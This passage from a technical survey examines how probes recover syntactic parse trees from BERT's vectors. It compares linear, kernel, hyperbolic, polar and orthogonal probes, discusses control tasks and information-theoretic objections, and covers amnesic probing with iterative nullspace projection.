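Another possible explanation is that the link lengths partly reflect trade-offs in fitting the probe. The probe has to fit all pairs of words at once, and most pairs are not directly linked. Stretching some kinds of link may reduce the error on longer distances.

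BERT can encode a relation well even when its links are long. Vigneaux and colleagues measured how often a probe on BERT-base recovers each relation. Fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries were among the relations recovered most often, although Coenen and colleagues had found their links to be among the longest. Adverbial clauses were among those recovered least often, although their links were among the shortest. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different sizes of BERT. But the pattern makes sense, since a link gets into the minimum spanning tree if it is shorter than the alternatives, whatever its absolute length.

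Vigneaux and colleagues found that the probe recovered a relation less often when its two words tended to stand far apart, and when many dissimilar words could serve as its head. Together with the spread of the word distances, these properties accounted for about 74% of the variance in recovery across 42 relations. The researchers did not test whether these properties also influence the lengths of the links. If they do, the "extra information" could have more to do with word order and vocabulary than with grammar.

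More recent evidence is consistent with grammar playing some part. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* tests newer models on sentences designed around phase theory, a proposal from Chomskyan linguistics that the grammar builds sentences in stages. The probe's distance between the relevant words was 2 to 3 in a plain version of the sentence, and the other conditions changed it by roughly 0.1 to 0.5. Tree distance is always a whole number of links, so the probe's distances clearly vary in finer steps than tree distances do. It is harder to establish whether phases are the reason.

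### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that squared distance is a possible and simple way to represent a tree. It doesn't explain why training BERT to fill in missing words would lead it to represent trees this way, and Coenen and colleagues don't test this experimentally.

It also makes success on any one sentence less impressive. A sentence has far fewer words than BERT's vectors have dimensions. As long as none of its word vectors is a weighted sum of the others, some matrix B will map the words to any chosen positions, including the Pythagorean embedding of a nonsensical tree. The finding about BERT therefore depends entirely on one B working for thousands of sentences it was not trained on.

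Later researchers have tried other descriptions of the geometry, and some of them recover trees more accurately.

### A non-linear kernel

In *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) objected that the Pythagorean account considers BERT's vectors in isolation from the layers that process them. They also saw no reason to expect BERT to encode syntax in a form that suits a linear map.

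Their probe replaces the dot product, which underlies ordinary distance, with a kernel, another function κ that measures how similar two vectors are. The squared distance becomes κ(**h**ᵢ, **h**ᵢ) − 2κ(**h**ᵢ, **h**ⱼ) + κ(**h**ⱼ, **h**ⱼ). Using the dot product of the mapped vectors as the kernel gives back Hewitt and Manning's formula. The most successful alternative was the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, for which the formula works out as

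squared distance = 2 − 2 exp(−‖B(**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ)‖² / 2σ²)

Here σ sets how quickly similarity decreases with distance. The probe still learns only the entries of B, so it has no more parameters than the linear one. White and colleagues tested it on the final layer of multilingual BERT in six languages.

| Language | UUAS, linear | UUAS, RBF | Distance Spearman, linear | Distance Spearman, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
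| Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| English | 58.0 | 62.8 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 63.1 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 71.9 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 61.7 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

White and colleagues' RBF probe recovered more links than the linear probe in every language. They also tried two other non-linear kernels. One helped only in English and Tamil, and the other lowered UUAS in every language. They conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly.

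The formula is a reason to doubt this. The RBF distance rises whenever ‖B(**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ)‖² rises, so the two put all pairs of words in the same order. Minimum spanning trees and rank correlations depend only on that order, so the B from a trained RBF probe would get exactly the same UUAS and distance Spearman if it were used as a plain linear probe. The higher scores therefore show that training with the kernel finds a B that is better at recovering links, not that a linear map can't recover them.

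White and colleagues' explanation of the mixed Spearman results fits this reading. The RBF distance levels off as it approaches 2. With σ = 1, it maps squared distances of 1, 4 and 9 to 0.79, 1.73 and 1.98. Training therefore depends mostly on pairs of words that are close in the tree, which helps the probe find links but not rank longer distances.

They also argue that the kernel resembles self-attention. To decide how much one word's vector should contribute to another's, BERT exponentiates a dot product of two mapped vectors. If the mapped vectors all have length 1, the RBF kernel is the same expression up to a constant factor. BERT's attention might therefore pick up syntactic closeness directly from the vectors. But this argument rests on resemblance, and BERT uses two different maps in its dot product. Also, no attention layer reads the final-layer vectors that White and colleagues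 tested. They reply to the second point that each layer passes on most of its input, so the final vectors should be similar in form to earlier ones.

### Hyperbolic probes

Chen and colleagues instead questioned the assumption that the space is flat. In a tree where every node has two children, the number of nodes doubles with each level. The volume of a ball in flat space grows only as a fixed power of its radius, so deep trees get crowded. In hyperbolic space, which has constant negative curvature, volume grows exponentially, as the number of nodes does. *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls hyperbolic space a "continuous version of trees".

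Chen and colleagues used the Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic space in which every point lies inside a ball of radius 1 and distances stretch towards the edge. A point halfway from the centre to the edge is at distance 1.1 from the centre, a point 90% of the way is at 2.9, and a point 99% of the way is at 5.3. The probe maps each contextual vector to 64 dimensions with a matrix P, moves the result into the ball, and applies a second matrix, Q, there. It is trained like Hewitt and Manning's probe and still squares the distances.

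| Vectors | UUAS, flat | UUAS, hyperbolic | Distance Spearman, flat | Distance Spearman, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right chain | 48.9 | 45.7 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ELMo, layer 0 | 26.8 | 25.8 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 79.8 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 85.1 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 85.9 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

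The hyperbolic probe does better on contextual vectors but no better on the two baselines. Chen and colleagues see this as evidence that it is more sensitive to syntax without having become a parser itself. For contrast, they added a recurrent layer to a version of the probe trained for distance and depth together, and its UUAS on ELMo's layer 0 rose from 19.3 to 74.1. The hyperbolic probe's advantage was clearest for long sentences and for relations whose words tend to be far apart.

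Some of the improvement may come from the training, however, because Chen and colleagues' probe also scores higher on depth, where the two geometries are equivalent. Moving a vector into the ball makes its distance from the centre twice its original length, and applying Q there has the same effect as multiplying the vector by Q before the move. The squared distance from the centre is then 4‖QP**h**‖², which is Hewitt and Manning's depth formula with B = 2QP. The two depth probes can therefore make identical predictions, yet Chen and colleagues report a root accuracy of 91.3 on BERT-base, against 88.0 for the flat probe. The flat scores match those Hewitt and Manning published, so differences in training are the likely cause.

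Probing with different curvatures gives better evidence that geometry matters for distance. Scores peaked near a curvature of −1, the standard value for the Poincaré ball, and approached those of the flat probe as the curvature went to 0. Chen and colleagues still say they cannot conclude that BERT's syntactic space is hyperbolic. Coenen and colleagues had suggested that Pythagorean embeddings might often make hyperbolic geometry unnecessary.

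*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measures Gromov hyperbolicity in newer models, across layers and kinds of prompt. Gromov hyperbolicity is a measure of how far a set of distances departs from the distances in some tree, and computing it requires neither a probe nor a treebank. This doesn't answer Hewitt and Manning's question, because the vectors could be tree-like without following the parse, and a parse tree stored in a small part of the space might hardly affect distances between whole vectors.

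### The polar probe

Distance leaves out the type and direction of each link. "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" have the same links between the same words, so their tree distances are identical. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, therefore trained a probe to use the direction from one linked word's vector to the other's. Chi and colleagues had studied this direction mainly through plots.

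Their polar probe is still a single matrix. Its loss is Hewitt and Manning's plus 10 times an angular loss, which pushes the mapped arrows of two links to be parallel (cosine similarity 1) if the links have the same relation and perpendicular (cosine similarity 0) if they don't. After training, adding up the arrows for each relation gives a typical arrow for it. The probe assigns a new link to the relation whose typical arrow is most nearly parallel to the link's own. Whether the two arrows point the same way or opposite ways determines which word is the head.

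This allows a stricter score, the labelled attachment score, which counts a link only if its words, direction and relation are all correct. On English web text, all three models scored highest at layer 16, with 70.2 for BERT-large, 62.9 for Llama-2-7B and 60.6 for Mistral-7B. BERT-large did best despite being about 20 times smaller than the other two, and Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the probe works best on models trained to fill in gaps. In their tests on Llama-2-7B, a mapped space of 128 dimensions worked best, and UUAS was no better or worse than with the structural probe.

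They also measured how reliably direction separates the relations. On this measure, 100% means that two links of the same relation always have more similar directions than two links of different relations, and 50% is chance. The polar probe reached 95%, but only 50% on an untrained network. The raw vectors reached 80% and the structural probe 74%. That ranking is in tension with Chi and colleagues' plots, in which the structural probe's map seemed to make relations easier to separate.

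Diego-Simón and colleagues think the raw vectors probably got their score because words of the same class, such as nouns or verbs, lie close together. An arrow from an article to a noun would then have a typical direction even if BERT represented no relation between the two words. Subjects and objects are a better test because both typically link a noun to a verb, and their arrows did point in different directions.

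The polar probe's target conflicts with an exact Pythagorean embedding, in which all the links in a sentence are perpendicular. The example sentence has two links between an article and a noun, The–dog and the–cats. If both links had the same vector, the two articles would be as close together as "dog" and "cats", at squared distance 1, although their tree distance is 3. The spanning tree might then join the articles. If the two vectors instead have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the articles are at squared distance 2 and the correct links remain the shortest. When a sentence repeats a relation, one space can therefore encode both distance and direction only approximately.

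The squared distances might also result from the directions in which BERT encodes relations between words. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, take up a suggestion from Chi and colleagues' work that the difference between two linked words' vectors encodes the relation between them. If the difference vectors for different relations are nearly perpendicular and similar in length, then by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between two words is roughly proportional to the number of links between them, at least where no relation repeats along the path. Tree distance would then be a by-product of storing relations. Wattenberg and Viégas propose searching the differences between vectors for such relations automatically, without treebank labels.

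In 2025 tests with controlled sentences, Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's as more words separated subject and verb. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) extends the probe to relations between entities that a text describes, including structures that are not trees. The distance between two entities again indicates whether they are related, and the direction indicates how.

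However, the theorem guarantees that a layout exists only for trees, and the 2026 study lists many-to-many relations among the structures its probe cannot represent accurately. For example, no exact layout exists for two teachers who share the same three pupils. If each teacher is at squared distance 1 from each pupil, and the pupils are at squared distance 2 from one another, the squared distance between the teachers can be at most 1.33. It would need to be 2, because the teachers are two links apart.

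## The objection that the result depends on the probe

White and colleagues' kernel probe recovered more links than the linear probe only because of its training. The wider problem is that researchers train probes on parse trees, so a probe's score depends on what BERT's vectors contain, what the probe learned from the trees, and how researchers score it. When two probes give different results, it isn't obvious which one describes BERT.

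### A parser with the same parameters

To isolate the effect of the training, Hall Maudslay and colleagues kept Hewitt and Manning's distance formula, still learning the matrix B, but replaced the loss with that of a structured perceptron, a standard method for training dependency parsers. They argue that a different loss doesn't make a probe more complex, since the number of parameters stays the same.

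The structural probe's loss adds up the errors in all the distances. The perceptron's loss compares two trees instead:

loss = (total predicted distance along the true tree's links) − (total along the minimum spanning tree's links)

The minimum spanning tree has the smallest total length of any tree, so the loss is never negative. It reaches zero when no tree has a smaller total length than the true one. Until then, training shortens the true links and lengthens the wrong ones in the spanning tree.

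In the earlier example of "dog", "barks" and "cats", the squared distances before the map are 49.9 for dog–barks, 5.2 for dog–cats and 27.3 for cats–barks. The true tree's total is 55.1 and the minimum spanning tree's is 32.5, so the perceptron's loss is 22.6. After the map, the distances are 0.9, 1.2 and 2.3. The true tree is now the minimum spanning tree, so the perceptron's loss is 0. The structural probe's loss is still about 0.13, because none of the three distances exactly matches the distance in the true tree.

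Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained the structural probe and the parser on the last layer of multilingual BERT, using up to 12,000 sentences per language from Universal Dependencies. The languages were Arabic, Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Tamil and Turkish. The parser had a higher UUAS in seven of the nine languages, including English, where it led by 11.1 points, but the structural probe had a higher distance Spearman in all nine.

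An 11-point difference is large compared with the gap between models in Hewitt and Manning's experiment, where BERT-large beat BERT-base by less than 3 points. The two studies used different treebanks and layers, but the comparison suggests that changing the probe's loss can matter more than changing the model.

### Why the two scores disagree

To minimise the structural probe's loss, B has to put all the distances in a sentence in the right order. The perceptron's loss only requires linked words to be near each other and all other pairs to be far apart.

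Suppose that in "The dog near the cats barks" every linked pair of words were at distance 1 and every other pair at 1.5. The perceptron's loss would be 0 and UUAS would be 100%. But "The" would be as far from "cats", two links away, as from "near", three links away, and distance Spearman would be only 0.83.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested this explanation by computing the minimum spanning tree from each probe's predictions, then counting links in that tree to get new distances. In the example, this would turn the 1s and 1.5s into the right numbers. On average across the nine languages, it removed the structural probe's advantage and left the parser ahead by only 0.0006.

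It is a little surprising that the parser didn't do better, since it found more of the correct links. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that computing distances from the tree magnifies the parser's remaining errors, because one wrong link can change many distances.

"A Tale of a Probe and a Parser" tentatively recommends UUAS, because parsing researchers have long used it and understand it well, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a new score. But Hewitt and Manning had a reason to use distance Spearman, since their hypothesis was about distances. The parser is the better tool for testing whether a linear map can recover parse trees from BERT, and its results suggest that the structural probe understates what the vectors contain. Its UUAS is not evidence for or against the claim that squared distances match tree distances.

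The result counts against treating the learned map as BERT's own. One linear map of the same vectors approximates all the tree distances, while another mostly separates pairs of words that are close in the tree from pairs that are far apart. The researcher's choice of loss determines which map training finds.

A probe's overall UUAS also depends partly on the mix of grammatical relations in the test sentences. When Vigneaux and colleagues computed UUAS separately for each relation, objects scored higher than subjects. Links between loosely joined clauses ("I learned my lesson: don't forget to set the timer") scored far lower than links to "there" in sentences like "there is a problem", although the two kinds of link are about equally common. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that for words about ten links below the root, the probe was no more accurate than the raw vectors.

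### Whether either probe finds trees by itself

A reviewer objected that the perceptron has the idea of a tree built into its training, so it can't show whether a probe discovers trees "organically". Hall Maudslay and colleagues accept the point in a footnote to their paper, but reply that it applies equally to the structural probe, which learns from the same trees converted into tables of distances.

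The reply seems right. Both methods also end by computing a minimum spanning tree, which produces a tree even from random distances, so getting a tree out of BERT is no evidence that one was there. The evidence has to come from comparing how well the tree matches the true parse with how well the same procedure does when the vectors or the targets contain no syntax.

Using a method without training doesn't avoid the problem. In *Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT's Syntactic Competence*, Niu, Lu and colleagues (2022) re-examined perturbed masking, a method with no trained parameters. It measures how much hiding one word changes BERT's vector for another, and an algorithm then uses these measurements to divide the sentence into nested phrases. On short *Wall Street Journal* sentences, the method scored 58.0 on F1, which measures agreement with the true phrases and has a maximum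 of 100. A fixed tree that always branches to the right scored 56.7, and the same algorithm scored 51.6 on random vectors. Most of the score therefore came from the algorithm's assumptions about the shape of trees.

Niu and colleagues prefer to keep supervised probes and check them by ablation. They remove one source of information at a time, such as BERT's vectors, and measure how much worse the probe performs. They conclude that BERT's vectors contain important syntactic information, but not enough to reproduce whole phrase-structure trees.

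### Control tasks and selectivity

Testing a probe on new sentences can reveal that it has only fitted its training examples. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that of 591 probes that fitted their training examples almost perfectly, 426 failed almost completely on new ones. But a probe that passes this test may still be relying on familiar words, since new sentences mostly contain words it has already seen. It could learn from the treebank how each word usually behaves and then recognise those words in new sentences, even if the vectors contained no information about syntax beyond the identity of each word.

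Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how well a probe can memorise answers. They keep the vectors and the probe but replace the correct answers with random ones. Each distinct word keeps one random answer wherever it appears, so the probe can succeed only by memorising the answer for each word.

For part-of-speech tagging, each word gets one of 45 tags at random, so "dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. For predicting heads, each word randomly gets one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. If "dog" gets the last-word rule, its head is "barks" in "The dog near the cats barks" and "bone" in "The dog buried a bone".

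Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They measured it on the first contextual layer of ELMo, not on BERT. These are the results with default settings:

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tags | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
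| Heads | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Heads | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Heads | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The linear tagging probe is almost as accurate as the one with a hidden layer but much worse at learning random tags, so its 97.2% accuracy is better evidence about ELMo. The probe with one hidden layer that predicts each word's syntactic head learned random rules for assigning heads slightly better than it learned the real heads.

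The bilinear probe is the most similar to the structural probe, because it also combines two words' vectors through a single matrix. But the structural probe is more constrained. It couldn't represent the random rules on which the bilinear probe scored 82.4%, because its distance from a word to itself is always 0 and its distance from "dog" to "barks" always equals the distance from "barks" to "dog". The numbers also depend on the training settings. With dropout, which randomly blanks out part of the input during training, the bilinear probe's selectivity rose from 6.6 to 16.7.

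Selectivity also affects how to interpret the baselines. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on a recurrent layer with random weights, much like Hewitt and Manning's strongest baseline. The bilinear probe's selectivity was −4.3 on that layer and about 7 on the trained layer. Words seem easier to identify from the random layer's vectors, and probes use this. If the structural probe does too, part of its score on the random layer comes from recognising words, and the gap between its scores on random and trained vectors understates what training adds.

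### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that selectivity rewards probes for being bad at memorising. They note that the ideal solution to a control task would be a lookup table with no learned parameters, which would return the stored answer for each familiar word and the most common answer for any new word. They see no reason to penalise probes for memorising, since knowing a language also involves a good deal of it.

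In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompting-based probe scored 74.5% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the study's other tests had suggested the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* therefore questions the assumption that vectors can't contain random answers. Each random tag depends only on the word, and a contextual vector usually identifies its word, so in that sense the vector contains the answer.

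Control tasks are still used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents selectivity as the check on a probe's accuracy. Some researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies vectors from different points in a model's step-by-step reasoning, where position alone helps to predict the outcome. One of its controls gives every vector at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, and all 50 main probes outperformed this control.

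The nearest equivalent of a control task for parse trees is the left-to-right chain baseline. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that a control task is unnecessary if the probe is linear and its training data contains none of the test words. Hewitt and Manning's probe meets only the first condition, which is one reason other researchers later tested it on nonsense words.

### Random trees and the orthogonal probe

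Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, tested more directly whether a distance probe can memorise. They trained structural probes on BERT-large to predict distances in randomly generated trees, and scored them on the training sentences, where any memorising would show. The Spearman correlation between predicted and true distances was 0.242, compared with 0.843 for real parse trees on sentences the probe had not seen.

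The probe can therefore memorise very little. Even the 0.242 may not come entirely from memorising. Limisiewicz and Mareček suspect that the probe learns facts that hold in every tree. For example, two words that are each one link from a third must be two links from each other.

However, random trees are harder to memorise than Hewitt and Liang's random answers, which are fixed for each word, so the probe's low score on random trees doesn't rule out that it relies on word identity. The structural probe's low UUAS on ELMo's context-free layer 0 is better evidence on this point.

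Limisiewicz and Mareček also redesigned the probe. Any matrix B can be written as UDVᵀ, where Vᵀ rotates the space (or reflects it), D stretches or shrinks each coordinate, and U rotates the result. The last rotation doesn't change any lengths, so it drops out of the distance:

predicted distance = Σₖ *d*ₖ² (**v**ₖ · (**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ))²

The **v**ₖ are perpendicular directions of length 1, and each *d*ₖ sets how much its direction counts. This *orthogonal probe* can express exactly the same distances as Hewitt and Manning's, but it learns the rotation and the scaling separately. A penalty during training keeps the directions perpendicular. The table compares the two probes on BERT-large, using trees from Universal Dependencies.

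| Score | Structural probe | Orthogonal probe |
|---|---|---|
| UUAS | 82.3 | 82.5 |
| Distance Spearman, real trees | 0.843 | 0.842 |
| Distance Spearman, random trees | 0.242 | 0.220 |
| Depth Spearman, real trees | 0.856 | 0.858 |
| Depth Spearman, random trees | 0.206 | 0.136 |

The orthogonal probe is as accurate as the original probe on real trees and memorises slightly less. Since both can express the same distances, the difference must come from training, which reduced most of the *d*ₖ to almost zero. Parse-tree distances needed only 189 of the 1,024 directions, while random trees needed 399. With a further penalty on the number of directions, 76 still gave a Spearman correlation of 0.835 for distance. For depth, a single direction gave 0.822.

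The rotation is essential. When Limisiewicz and Mareček trained only the scaling, the Spearman correlation for distances fell to 0.513, so the directions that encode the tree don't line up with the individual coordinates of BERT's vectors.

A shared rotation also lets researchers compare where BERT-large encodes different properties. Limisiewicz and Mareček trained one probe for several properties at once, including parse trees, word position, and distances in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. At layer 16, the probe used 126 directions for parse-tree distance. It used 23 of these for the distance between word positions and none for WordNet distance. Joint training also raised selectivity, which they define as the average correlation for real structures minus the average for random ones, from 0.673 with separate structural probes to 0.726.

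*Examining Cross-lingual Contextual Embeddings with Orthogonal Structural Probes* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2021), a follow-up on multilingual BERT, used the split between rotation and scaling to compare nine languages. Giving each language its own rotation but the same scaling left the average Spearman correlation for distance unchanged at about 0.83. Sharing the rotation as well lowered it by 0.015 on average and by 0.039 in Chinese. Limisiewicz and Mareček take this as a sign that the languages' tree geometries have the same shape but different orientations. The evidence for the same shape is fairly weak, because a separate rotation for each language leaves the probe a lot of freedom.

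The new design doesn't seem to change comparisons between models much. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found a strong correlation between the two probes' scores across many language models.

### The information-theoretic reply

Pimentel and colleagues have a more basic objection to the idea that a probe measures how much syntax BERT's vectors contain. They define the amount as mutual information, which is how much knowing the vectors reduces uncertainty about the grammatical property:

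I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here T is the property and R is the vectors. H(T) is the uncertainty about T, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R.

BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone. By the data-processing inequality, processing something can't add information, so the vectors can't contain more information about the parse than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues also assume that no two contextual vectors are ever exactly the same, which is almost certain for lists of several hundred numbers. One could then, in principle, work out the sentence from the vectors, so they contain exactly as much information about the parse as the sentence does, whatever BERT has learned.

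The same argument applies to a model with random weights, as long as its vectors also differ from one another. Yet Chi and colleagues' probe did far better on trained multilingual BERT than on the randomised version, and a difference in information can't explain that gap.

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) helps to show what it is instead. For probes that predict probabilities, the average error (the cross-entropy) breaks down as

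error = H(T) − I(T; R) + the probe's failure to fit the true probabilities

The first two terms are the same for trained and randomised vectors, so any difference in score comes from the third. The same reasoning applies to the structural probe, although the formula doesn't apply exactly because the probe predicts distances rather than probabilities. The probe does better on trained BERT because the information is in a form the probe can use.

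Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, because it gives the closest estimate of the information. They tested multilingual BERT this way in 11 languages, on the task of naming the relation between two linked words. In English, the initial uncertainty about the relation was 4.48 bits. It fell to 1.00 with fastText's context-free word vectors and to 0.45 with BERT's, so context removed another 0.55 bits, or 12% of the initial uncertainty. The gain from context was largest in English and below 5% in five of the languages.

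These small gains don't carry over to Hewitt and Manning's result. Pimentel and colleagues' probe is given two words that are already linked, while the structural probe has to find the links, and context helps much more with that task.

Their estimates also show why real probes don't measure information alone. For part-of-speech tags in Basque, BERT's vectors appeared to contain 0.06 bits less than fastText's. In theory this is impossible, because a contextual vector also identifies the word. Pimentel and colleagues explain that the probe had too little data to learn to extract everything.

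They therefore recommend that researchers study *ease of extraction*, but they don't define it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) defines it by how many bits it takes to send the correct answers to someone who already has the vectors, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A complex probe that only memorises therefore scores badly, and researchers don't need to tune the probe for selectivity. Another definition, V-information, counts only the information that a chosen family of probes can extract. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes using it to measure what vectors add beyond a baseline. Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase as a network processes its input.

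Hewitt and Manning's claim fits this last definition well if the chosen family is the set of linear distance maps. They claimed only that BERT's vectors hold the tree in a particular form, not that BERT adds information about syntax, so the theorem doesn't contradict them. The advice to use the best possible probe also doesn't suit their question, because a deep network could recover the tree from vectors with a quite different geometry.

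Pimentel and colleagues grant that simple probes can show whether information in the vectors is arranged so that the next stage of processing can easily use it. In BERT, the next stage is another layer, which begins by applying linear maps to the vectors, as a linear probe does. So if a linear map can recover a tree from the vectors, the tree is in a convenient form for BERT's later layers, whether or not they use it.

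## The objection that encoded information may go unused

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed a direct test of whether a model uses the information in its vectors. If BERT uses a property to predict words, removing that property from its vectors should make the predictions worse. If the predictions stay just as good, the property probably wasn't important to them.

There is evidence that models encode linguistic properties that are irrelevant to their training task. Elazar and colleagues cite experiments by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which probes recovered such properties.

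### Removing a property step by step

Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to remove a property. The algorithm first trains a linear classifier to predict the property, such as a word's part of speech, from the contextual vectors. The classifier has a matrix W with one row of weights for each label. Multiplying a vector by W gives a score for each label, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score.

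Any part of the vector that is perpendicular to every row of W has no effect on the scores. Vectors that consist only of such parts make up the *nullspace* of W. INLP projects every contextual vector onto the nullspace, which deletes exactly what the classifier was using. For a single row **w** of length 1, the projection is

new **h** = **h** − (**w** · **h**)**w**

and the classifier's score for the new vector is always 0.

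One round is often not enough, because the vectors may contain the property more than once. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives the example of a vector (*y*, *y*). If the classifier uses only the first number, the projection leaves (0, *y*), and a new classifier can recover the value from the second. INLP therefore trains a new classifier on the projected vectors, projects again, and repeats. Elazar and colleagues stopped once the classifier's accuracy was within one point of the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

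Jiang's experiments on small models show how much repeating the removal matters. The models learned artificial tasks, such as tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. After one direction was removed, a retrained probe was within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases. On two of the three tasks, the models lost less than 5% of their accuracy when one direction was removed. Removing all the directions that INLP found usually eliminated 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated less than 4%. Someone who removed only the first direction would have wrongly concluded that these models didn't use the information.

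### Two controls

Any large change to a vector can spoil a prediction, so Elazar and colleagues also tested removing the same number of random directions. If this harmed predictions at least as much as removing the property did, they did not count the experiment as evidence that BERT uses the property.

Another control checks whether INLP removed more than the property. Elazar and colleagues appended 32 numbers encoding the correct label to each altered vector, then trained these numbers and the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the label is enough to explain the damage. They call this control "selectivity", but it differs from Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name.

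The label control is lenient because knowing a hidden word's correct part of speech makes the word easier to guess, so the label can also make up for other losses. In one experiment with masked words, accuracy was 57.0% before any removal and 66.5% after Elazar and colleagues removed the part of speech and put it back.

### What BERT lost

Elazar and colleagues worked with the last layer of BERT-base, whose vectors go straight to the layer that predicts words. They ran each experiment twice, once with the word visible in the input, so that BERT mostly had to reproduce it, and once with the word masked, as in BERT's training. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the visible words and 57% to 58% of the masked ones. The table gives its accuracy after removal.

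| Property | Probe accuracy (visible) | Visible, property removed | Visible, random directions removed | Masked, property removed | Masked, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.00 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.50 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 6.01 | 24.69 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.34 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 33.28 | 54.55 |
| Named-entity type | 93.53 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 48.39 | 56.88 |
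| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 56.89 | 57.46 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 56.19 | 57.27 |

The evidence of use is clearest for part of speech. Removing the 12-tag version of this information did far more damage than removing random directions, especially to function words. When words were masked, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final".

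Dependency labels, such as subject or object, are the property most closely related to the parse tree. With the words visible, removing this information cut accuracy from 94.12 to 7.05 percent, but removing random directions instead cut it to 12.31 percent. INLP had removed 41 directions in each of 18 rounds, for a total of 738 in a space of 768 dimensions. Restoring the correct labels raised accuracy only to 73.78 percent, so INLP had also removed other information.

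When words were masked, removing dependency-label information and applying the random control both left BERT with an accuracy of 4.67. By Elazar and colleagues' criterion, this result is not evidence that BERT uses dependency labels to fill in a masked word.

It is no evidence against use either. INLP removed 820 directions this time, and the control removed 820 random ones. That many random directions almost certainly span a 768-dimensional space, so the control must have turned every vector into zeros. Removing the labels apparently did much the same, because it shifted BERT's predicted probabilities by the same amount as the control. Comparing two sets of erased vectors can't show whether BERT uses dependency labels.

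Phrase boundaries are Elazar and colleagues' main example of information that BERT encodes but doesn't use. Probes predicted them well, yet when the words were visible, removing the starts and ends of phrases raised accuracy slightly, from 94.00 to 94.21 and 94.32. But when the words were masked, removing them lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. These effects are small, but by the same criterion they are weak evidence of use. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries before the last layer. When they removed the boundaries from earlier layers with the words masked, layers 5 to 7 mattered most, which are close to the layer where Hewitt and Manning's probe works best.

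Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage to word prediction (the rank correlation across the six properties was smaller than 0.1). But raw accuracy is a poor basis for this comparison because it doesn't account for how accurate simple guessing would be. The probe for named entities scored 93.53%, but always guessing the most common label would score 86%. If the six properties are ranked by how much the probe improves on such guessing, the correlation with the damage is 0.77.

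Neither correlation means much with only six properties, particularly since INLP tends to remove more directions when a property has more labels. The experiments support the claim that a high probe score doesn't guarantee that the model uses the property, but they don't establish that probe scores and use are unrelated.

### Dependency labels and tree distance

A dependency label gives the kind of link between a word and its head, but not which word the head is. In "The dog near the cats behind the sheds barks", "sheds" has the same label whether "behind the sheds" describes the dog or the cats, but in the parse tree it is two links from "barks" in the first case and three in the second. Removing the labels therefore doesn't necessarily remove tree distances, and BERT could use one without the other.

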